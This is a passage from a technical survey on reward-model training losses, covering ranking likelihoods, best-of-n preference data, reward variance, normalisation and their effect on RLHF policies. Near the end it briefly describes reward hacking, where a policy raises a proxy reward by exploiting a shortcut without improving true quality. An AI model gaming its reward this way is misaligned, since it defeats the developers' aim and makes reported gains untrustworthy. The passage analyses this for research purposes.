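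Rankings that mix responses to different prompts would also constrain how scores compare across prompts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that their theory also covers such comparisons. If a labeller ranks a tax answer above a poem, the two prompts' scores can no longer shift independently, and all the prompts connected by such comparisons share one free additive constant. The loss is the same, so the extra information comes from the labels.

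### Near-duplicate responses

Plackett-Luce relies on an assumption about why labellers disagree. Tang and Feng describe the standard derivation, in which a labeller values each response at its score plus random noise and picks the one with the highest total. If the noise is independent for each response and follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax of the scores.

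Independence fails when two responses are nearly the same. Suppose X explains a concept with an analogy and Y explains it with a formula, and half the labellers prefer each approach. Now add Y′, which is Y with one word changed. Labellers who prefer the analogy rank X first and the rest rank it last, so nobody ranks it second. Under Plackett-Luce with equal scores, a third of labellers would.

The pushes from the worked example show what happens to X. It comes first half of the time and last half of the time.

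| Loss | Average push on X from equal scores | Best gap, X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Plackett-Luce | −1/12 | −0.25 |
| Top choice | +1/6 | +0.69 |

All-pairs training recovers the even split between X and Y. The top-choice loss favours X because the votes for formulas are divided between two copies, while Plackett-Luce gives X a lower score because X so often comes last. In both cases, X's score changes only because the rankings include a duplicate of Y.

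This could matter because developers often sample all the responses to a prompt from the same language model, and many will share an approach or a style. In examples like this, the top-choice loss would penalise whatever the near-duplicates have in common, and Plackett-Luce would reward it. Tang and Feng mention choice models that allow correlated noise among similar items, such as nested logit, but those require a way to group the responses.

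### Full rankings against pairs

Zhu and colleagues compare the full Plackett-Luce likelihood with the all-pairs method mathematically. They assume that labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model, that the true reward is a linear function θ·φ of a known feature vector φ, and that θ and φ have bounded size. They also treat K as a small constant, arguing that people have trouble comparing more than about seven items.

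Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true θ as the number of rankings n grows. Their remaining errors, multiplied by √n, approach normal distributions with different variances. For the full likelihood, the variance is I⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information. For all pairs, it is

V = Σ⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] Σ⁻¹,

where G is the gradient of the loss from one ranking and Σ is the average curvature of the loss. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal Σ and V would reduce to Σ⁻¹. But pairs from the same ranking share responses, so one surprising placement shifts several of them together and makes G more variable. V can't be smaller than I⁻¹, because no regular estimator beats the full likelihood in very large samples.

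The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, but the formulas are simple when all the responses to a prompt have equal true scores. One ranking of K responses is then worth 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent pairs with the all-pairs method and 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) with the full likelihood. A choice of only the best response is worth 2(K − 1)/K. An independent pair is a fresh judgement on two responses drawn at random from the same kind of set.

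| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with all pairs | Worth with the full likelihood | Worth of a top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain about as much information as 11 independent pairs. Training on all pairs extracts less information than using the full likelihood of the ranking, so it needs 4% more data to match it for rankings of three responses and 14% more for rankings of nine. These figures assume that the responses have equal true scores, and they change if the scores differ.

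Rankings do not necessarily save labour either. Sorting nine items by comparing two at a time can take 19 or more comparisons, and the resulting ranking here is worth only about 12 independent pairs. The advantage has to come from people ranking the items faster than they could make those comparisons, or from generating and scoring fewer responses.

Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in simulations with random three-dimensional features and 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage grew with the length of the ranking. Their finite-sample error bound is nevertheless worse for the full likelihood, because only that bound includes a factor that grows as K². They attribute this to a loose proof.

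The theorem has limited application to reward models because it concerns how precisely a head can be estimated on a frozen backbone, and the researchers note that InstructGPT's features also changed during training. The comparison also assumes that the Plackett-Luce model is true. In the example with near-duplicates, more data would bring the full-likelihood estimate of the gap closer to −0.25, while the all-pairs estimate would converge to 0. The full likelihood's gain of a few per cent in efficiency may not be worth that risk.

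### Ranked lists in robot control

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models with both kinds of loss on the same ranked lists. Their method, LiRE, learns rewards for simulated robot tasks such as pressing a button or closing a box. The responses here are 25-step segments of robot movement. A script with access to the true reward compares two segments at a time and labels one as better or both as equal.

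LiRE builds each list by binary search. It compares a new segment with the middle of the existing list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, until it finds the right place. With up to 100 labels per list, each list has about nine distinct levels, and each label yields about 11 pairs. The drawback is less variety, because LiRE covers only about one segment for every two labels, whereas independent pairs cover two segments per label.

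Choi and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the preference formula with a linear score function, so that P(A preferred) = r_A / (r_A + r_B) for positive scores. These scores correspond to Bradley and Terry's original strengths p. Multiplying all the scores by a constant now leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding a constant changes them, so the formula fixes the zero point but leaves the unit free. This property comes from the score function and does not depend on the use of rankings.

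The researchers trained a robot policy on the learned reward and measured how often the policy succeeded. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged here over eight tasks.

| Training data and loss | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, exponential | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Ranked lists, all pairs, exponential | 45.9 | – |
| Independent pairs, linear | 53.7 | – |
| Ranked lists, all pairs, linear | 74.8 | 82.9 |
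| Ranked lists, ListNet | 67.0 | 70.1 |

The lists helped much more with the linear score function than with the exponential one. Some of this difference reflects slow training. When the researchers trained the reward models for 5,000 epochs instead of 300, success with the exponential function rose to 56.7% with independent pairs and 74.6% with ranked lists, so the benefit of ranking grew to about 18 points. One of the researchers also labelled 200 comparisons by hand for each method on a single task. With the exponential function, success was 38% with independent pairs and 78% with ranked lists.

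For the listwise version, Choi and colleagues used ListNet with evenly spaced targets and ten segments per step. They didn't use the Plackett-Luce likelihood because they thought summing over permutations would take too much computation, but the likelihood of a single observed ranking doesn't require that sum. They conclude that the pairwise loss is more stable and performs better on most tasks. The pairwise loss performed better in 11 of the 16 comparisons, counting each task once per label budget.

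The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. With 500 labels, one task accounts for almost the entire gap: pressing a button behind a wall, where the pairwise loss reached 79% and ListNet 18%. On the other seven tasks, they average 74.2% and 74.0%, respectively. The reported spread between random seeds was also smaller for ListNet on six of the eight tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about stability. With 1,000 labels, the pairwise loss still leads by about six points when the button task is excluded. ListNet did better on the two sweeping tasks with both 500 and 1,000 labels.

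The score function may also have affected the results. The pairwise results in this comparison use a linear function, while the definition of the listwise loss allows any increasing positive function. If the ListNet runs used the exponential function, they are better compared with the pairwise result of 45.9%, which would put ListNet 21 points ahead. Evenly spaced targets could also have hurt ListNet on tasks where a few segments are far better than the rest. So the experiment is good evidence for collecting ranked lists in this setting, but it doesn't reliably show which loss to use on them.

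### Best-of-n preference data

Many developers sample N responses, pair the best one with one other response, and discard the rest. The rejected response in the pair may be the worst of the others or a random one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) examine what a reward model learns from such pairs when trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

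They start with a simplified case in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. The best score is then

r(y) = log( P_best(y) / P_base(y) ) + c(x),

where P_base is the probability that the generating model produces response y to prompt x, and P_best is the probability that y is the best of N samples. Write F for the share of the generator's responses that are no better than y. If each individual response is rare, the score is close to (N − 1) log F plus a constant. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N, the score is close to (N − 1) log(F / (1 − F)).

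For N = 4, these formulas give the following gaps:

| Two responses | Rejected response drawn at random | Rejected response is the worst of four |
|---|---|---|
| 90th against 50th percentile | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 50th against 10th percentile | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The scores put responses in the right order, but the gaps between them reflect where responses rank among the generator's outputs, not how much better one is than another. If a developer switches to a generator that produces many responses between A and B in quality, the gap between A and B grows, even though neither has changed. When the rejected response is picked at random, the model also separates poor responses from middling ones more widely than middling ones from good ones.

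In practice, both responses come from the same N samples. If the judge makes no mistakes, the better of the two is always chosen, so no finite gap between their scores is best, just as with unanimous labellers. The method then affects only which pairs appear and how often. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the scores are bounded and the class of score functions is convex, the result approaches the simplified case as N grows.

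A larger N widens the ideal gaps, which makes the ordering easier to learn from few examples, but it also concentrates the data on the very best responses. If the worst response is used as the rejected one, nearly every pair comes to compare the two extremes as N grows. Comparisons between middling responses become rare, so the model learns less about those responses.

The experiments partly confirm this trade-off. On synthetic data, a large N was better for small datasets, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten points more accurate than N = 8. In a language test, the researchers sampled responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, used a Skywork reward model as the judge and trained a linear head on the frozen Llama backbone. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, using a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses. On large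 datasets in this test, small N matched large N but did not beat it. Pairing the best response with the worst gave higher accuracy than pairing it with a randomly chosen rejected response on small datasets, and the same accuracy on large ones.

Pukdee and colleagues also changed the mix of candidate responses while keeping N = 4. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and including more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Extra high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy on school mathematics and general instructions. This fits the theory, since the extra responses no longer fall between the ones the test compares. The loss and backbone stayed the same, so the differences come entirely from the choice of pairs. On general instructions, accuracy means agreement with the Skywork model, including any bias it has. The mathematics test pairs a correct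 answer with an incorrect one, so accuracy there measures correctness.

### Listwise losses that train the generator

Much recent work on listwise losses trains the generator itself instead of a separate reward model. Tang and Feng extend DPO beyond pairs. One version puts DPO's log-ratio rewards into the top-choice softmax, and another applies the softmax repeatedly to learn the top k places.

They also derive a loss from the Mallows-RMJ model, which describes rankings by positions instead of noisy scores. For a pair, the loss is a prompt-dependent weight times σ(−Δ), without the logarithm in the plain loss. Its slope is largest at a gap of 0 and almost vanishes when the reward model's scores strongly contradict the label. At a gap of −5, the slope is 0.7% of the weight, compared with 0.993 for the plain loss. Labels that look wrong therefore have little influence, which protects against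 noise but also makes the reward model's confident mistakes hard to correct.

Tang and Feng report that their methods consistently beat competing ones on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They single out the Mallows-RMJ version, which also did well on ordinary pairs. Since a pair has only two responses to rank, the shape of the loss must contribute to that result.

Wang, Ermon and colleagues do something similar for image generators. They convert a reward model's scores for K images into softmax shares and subtract 1/K from each. These differences are exactly the updates ListNet would make to the scores if they all started equal. A penalty on large updates keeps the targets finite. The trained generators outperformed strong baselines, but the reward model stayed fixed, so the results aren't evidence of what a reward model would learn from a listwise loss.

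### Accuracy without features

None of these experiments compares the Plackett-Luce or top-choice loss with all-pairs training in a language reward model, and none measures whether a reward model's features change. Zhu and colleagues measured the error in θ, Choi and colleagues measured the robots' success, and Pukdee and colleagues measured accuracy on test pairs. Choi and colleagues also plotted learned rewards against true ones and found a stronger correlation when the model learned from ranked lists, but a correlation with total reward doesn't show which aspects of the movement the model tracks.

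A suitable test would be to train three reward models on the same rankings, one with each loss, and then score edited responses that differ only in correctness, length or coherence. The one-step calculation predicts that the top-choice model will be the worst at telling poor responses from very poor ones. Repeating the test with near-duplicates added to some of the rankings would show whether a response's score depends on how many others resemble it.

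## What the loss changes when a policy is trained on the reward

Reward models trained with different losses can rank every pair of responses the same way but leave different gaps between the scores. Their benchmark accuracy is then the same, and best-of-n sampling picks the same response with either. Reinforcement learning may still produce a different language model from each, because it also depends on the size of the gaps.

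### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n.

A reward model that orders almost all pairs of responses correctly is less safe than one that orders them all correctly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that a low rate of misordered pairs makes a well-tuned best-of-n optimal for win rate, which is how often its response beats one from the original model. That low rate doesn't guarantee high average quality, however. If a terrible response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and the reward model ranks it first, only 0.2% of random pairs are in the wrong order, but best-of-500 returns the terrible response 39% of the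 time.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, usually maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy generates response y, and π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability. The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

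π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

For two responses, training therefore adds Δ/β to the log-odds of A against B, where Δ = r_A − r_B. This optimum depends on the gap between the scores but not on the arbitrary zero point of pairwise scores, because a constant added to every score for the prompt cancels. The table shows how often the user would get A, the better response, if the starting model generates it 20% of the time and β = 1.

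| Reward gap | Policy trained with a KL penalty | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 59% |
| 4 | 93% | 59% |

Doubling every gap between rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a developer can undo it by doubling β, but no choice of β can undo a change in the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 3, and another scores them 0, 2 and 3. If the responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the best response a probability of 84% with the first model and 71% with the second. The middle response gets 11% with the first and 26% with the second.

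### One order, three policies

The misspelt word and the controversial answer from earlier sections show how a loss can affect relative spacing. In the first pair, 95% of labellers prefer the clean response, and in the second, 60% prefer A. The table gives the ideal gap for each pair and the share of the preferred response after training, again with equal starting probabilities and β = 1. The margin is 0 for the first pair and 3 for the second. The regression row uses the example ratings from the regression section.

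| Loss | Misspelt word: gap | Clean response | Controversial answer: gap | Response A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 2.9 | 95% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Margin | 2.9 | 95% | 2.3 | 91% |
| Regression on ratings | 0.1 | 52% | 1.4 | 80% |

All three losses order both pairs the same way. With the plain loss, the policy generates each response as often as labellers prefer it, so it nearly always gets the spelling right but changes its answer to the controversial question only a little. With regression, its answer to the controversial question changes more than its spelling does. Changing β makes both shifts larger or smaller but doesn't change which is larger. These figures are calculated from the ideal gaps, not measured in experiments.

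### The argument that only order matters

Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning it should score the better of any two responses higher. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition, and they write that such a transformation "won't affect optimization results". In a longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), they add that the Bradley-Terry loss also trains the model to fit calibrated probabilities, which may be harder than getting the order right.

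If annotators are more reliable when the true difference between two responses is larger, a model that agrees with nearly all of their noisy labels provably also gets nearly all of the true order right. The proof applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. When annotators agree with each other only 63% of the time, as on Anthropic-HH, no model can agree with more than about 75% of new labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover such data.

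One alternative to Bradley-Terry labels each chosen response a win and each rejected one a loss, trains a classifier on single responses, and uses the log-odds of a win as the score. If the classifier is a neural network, its training loss is the cross-entropy loss from the Skywork comparison. Because the classifier doesn't need pairs, it can also be another kind of model, such as a decision tree.

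The classifier's score estimates, in log-odds, how often a response beats a random opponent. Suppose three equally common responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 4, 1 and 0. On average, they beat the other two 97%, 39% and 14% of the time, so the classifier's ideal scores are 3.4, −0.5 and −1.8. The order is the same, but the gaps grow from 3 and 1 to 3.8 and 1.3. The order can change if opponents aren't random, because a good response that is compared only with a better one will usually be labeled a loss.

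Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs, using small models trained on fixed text embeddings. A gold reward model labelled responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and its labels had more mistakes on close pairs. When the reward models chose among 500 responses, the classifiers generally reached higher gold scores than the Bradley-Terry models. The classifiers' scores also fell less as label errors rose towards 38%, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

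In the Skywork comparison, the same classification loss scored six points below the plain loss on RewardBench. Skywork's curated labels probably contain fewer errors, which could explain the gap. But Skywork also trained a whole 27-billion-parameter model, so label noise may not be the only reason.

Sun and colleagues got a further gain by comparing responses to different prompts, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. The gain probably comes from more accurate labels. They calculate that, in one simple model of annotators, doubling the spread of true scores raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%.

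These experiments don't test the claim that order is enough for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues used best-of-n, for which the claim is true by definition, partly because training a policy for each of the 12,000 runs would have taken too much compute. They say order is enough for sampling-based optimisation and for contextual bandits, where an algorithm picks an action for each context. The calculations above show that order isn't enough when there is a KL penalty.

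Even without a penalty, the order of the scores may not determine which policy is best if the policy has to compromise. Suppose that it can either always give a middling response or give the best and the worst equally often. If the worst, middling and best responses score 0, 1 and 3, the mixture has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. If they score 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same but the middling response has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Language models face compromises like this because the same parameters affect their responses to many prompts.

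### Why low reward variance slows learning

Score gaps also affect how quickly a policy learns. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses.

If a policy generates response A with probability p and response B otherwise, and Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, then raising the log-odds of A increases the average reward at the rate p(1 − p)Δ. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p)Δ².

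| Probability of A | Reward gap | Reward variance | Slope of average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Learning is slow in the second row because the scores are close together, and in the third because the policy almost never generates A. Because learning depends on how often the policy generates A, the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

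Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training. They also show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small, which keeps a small initial gradient from growing quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

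A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training than an inaccurate one. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. One reward model orders them all correctly but gives them almost identical scores. Another scores one good response far above the rest and orders nearly all other pairs wrongly, so its accuracy is at most 0.2%. The policy soon learns to give the good response when trained with the second model, but can take arbitrarily long with the first. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. They stress that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training, since at almost any accuracy some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow.

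### Testing accuracy and variance separately

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on its choices with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The five differ in how many training pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and how many from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model is ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change the ranking of responses to any prompt. The table shows each model's normalised reward variance and its accuracy in percent.

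| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, half of the prompts shrunk | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

They then trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that here compares two sampled responses per prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly with the shrunken version of ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. One of the Bradley-Terry models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself for the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the Bradley-Terry models and could fall.

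The shrunken model is an extreme case. Its variance of 0.111 is the average of nearly 0 on the shrunken half of the prompts and about 0.22 on the other half, which is not far below ArmoRM's 0.256. The policy therefore gets almost no training signal on the shrunken prompts.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28 with the rise in true reward. This correlation is negative partly because the shrunken reward model is perfectly accurate, but a policy trained on it learns slowly.

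The link with true reward was weaker in three similar experiments, which used a smaller policy, different initial fine-tuning or another gold reward model. In these, variance correlated at 0.26 to 0.41 with the rise in true reward, and at 0.66 to 0.94 with the rise in training reward. There is therefore much stronger evidence that variance speeds up the optimisation of whatever reward the policy is trained on than that it improves quality.

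The experiments also don't compare losses. All five trained reward models used plain Bradley-Terry, and their variances differ because their training pairs do.

### What normalisation removes

Developers often normalise rewards before training the policy. Razin and colleagues subtracted the mean of each reward model's scores and divided by the standard deviation, both computed over ten responses to each of 500 prompts. With this normalisation, doubling all of a reward model's scores doesn't change the rewards used to train the policy.

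This method is sensitive to the zero point of each prompt's scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. Normalisation sets the total variance to 1, so the reward variance is the share of variance that lies within prompts. If scores have a variance of 1 within prompts and the prompts' averages also have a variance of 1, the share is 0.5. If the averages have a variance of 9 instead, the share is 0.1. Two pairwise models can therefore train a policy at different speeds even if, before normalisation, they give identical gaps between responses to the same prompt.

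Razin and colleagues also tried dividing rewards by the square root of the average within-prompt variance, which avoids this problem. With this scaling, the original reward variance had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rise in true reward. The scaling gives every reward model the same average variance, so average variance can't explain the remaining differences.

Normalising rewards separately for each prompt, as the algorithm GRPO usually does, removes more. With two responses per prompt, it preserves only which one scored higher, because every gap becomes the same size. The misspelt word and the controversial answer would then have equal influence, whatever the loss. With three or more responses, normalising also preserves their relative spacing. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while 0, 1.9 and 2 become −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76. In the second case, training makes the middle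 response more likely instead of leaving it alone.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant, the opposite operation, didn't change Razin and colleagues' results in preliminary experiments. They point out that the scaling amplifies the noise in gradient estimates as well as the signal. They also trained with Adam, which rescales updates and so cancels much of its effect.

### Margins, weights and ratings

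Razin and colleagues suggest that larger margins during reward-model training might raise reward variance, but they didn't test this. The predictions below are inferences from their results and from the ideal gaps derived in earlier sections.

A constant margin widens the reward gap for every pair except evenly split ones. Normalisation removes the average increase, but the relative gaps still change. Under the plain loss, the ideal gap for a 60% majority is 18% of the gap for a 90% majority. With a margin of 3, it is 46%, so contested preferences have more influence on the policy. A margin doesn't necessarily strengthen a shortcut, though. In the made-up dataset with length and correctness, the same margin halves the weight of length relative to correctness.

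Meta's margins split Llama 2's reward scores into two clusters. This could slow later training, because the large gap between the clusters stops adding to the reward variance once nearly all of a policy's responses fall in the upper cluster.

Scaled Bradley-Terry leaves the ideal reward gaps unchanged when both sides of a disagreement get the same weight, so a fully trained reward model should lead to the same policy as the plain loss. In a short run, heavily weighted pairs may get wider gaps, which would push the policy harder towards whatever separates the responses in those pairs. NVIDIA's similar results for plain, margin and scaled DPO don't settle this, since DPO has no separate reward scores to normalise.

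Ratings from 0 to 4 limit the reward gaps that a regression model learns, while a pairwise loss keeps widening the gaps for unanimous pairs. Without normalisation, the same β can therefore constrain the policy tightly under one reward model and loosely under the other. When β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the higher-scored response by 2.7, and a gap of 10 multiplies them by 22,000.

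Normalisation removes the overall difference but not the ceiling on ratings. As a policy improves, its predicted ratings bunch together near 4, so the reward variance falls and further learning slows. Pairwise scores can keep rising, which helps if they track quality but leads to reward hacking if they track a shortcut.

ArmoRM, which learned from bounded ratings, had a lower reward variance than the five pairwise models trained on its choices. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because when Razin and colleagues used a gold model trained on pairs, it also had a lower variance (0.35) than the models trained on its choices (0.41 to 0.68).

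### Faster learning or different learning

Scaling up all the reward gaps equally moves the policy further in the same direction, while changing their relative sizes can make it favour another feature. So a policy that improves faster hasn't necessarily learned something different.

Razin and colleagues tested four released reward models, and their results show why the distinction matters. The table gives each reward model's RewardBench accuracy in percent and how much the true reward, again measured by ArmoRM, rose for three policies after two epochs of training.

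| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Llama 3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM, Gemma 2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model came first for each of the smaller policies, although the lead for Pythia is within the variation between runs. The GRM model built on Llama came first for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, so the best choice of reward model may depend less on the policy than the results for the smaller policies suggest.

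RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies in the table and produced the largest rise in its own score. With the fine-tuned Llama policy, RM-Gemma-2B's score rose by 0.90, compared with 0.49 for the GRM model built on Gemma, but the true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, rose by about the same amount with both. The policy trained on RM-Gemma-2B learned quickly, but much of what it learned did not improve quality by ArmoRM's measure. SMORM's higher gold scores under PPO could likewise come from faster learning, a reward that tracks quality more closely, or both.

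Comparing policies at the same KL divergence helps to separate how far a policy has moved from whether it moved in a good direction. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, the policy trained on the shrunken ArmoRM moved slowly but in a better direction, reaching a given true reward with less divergence than policies trained on less accurate reward models. Finding out which features a margin or a bounded rating favours would also require measuring the length, confidence and correctness of the responses at each level of divergence.
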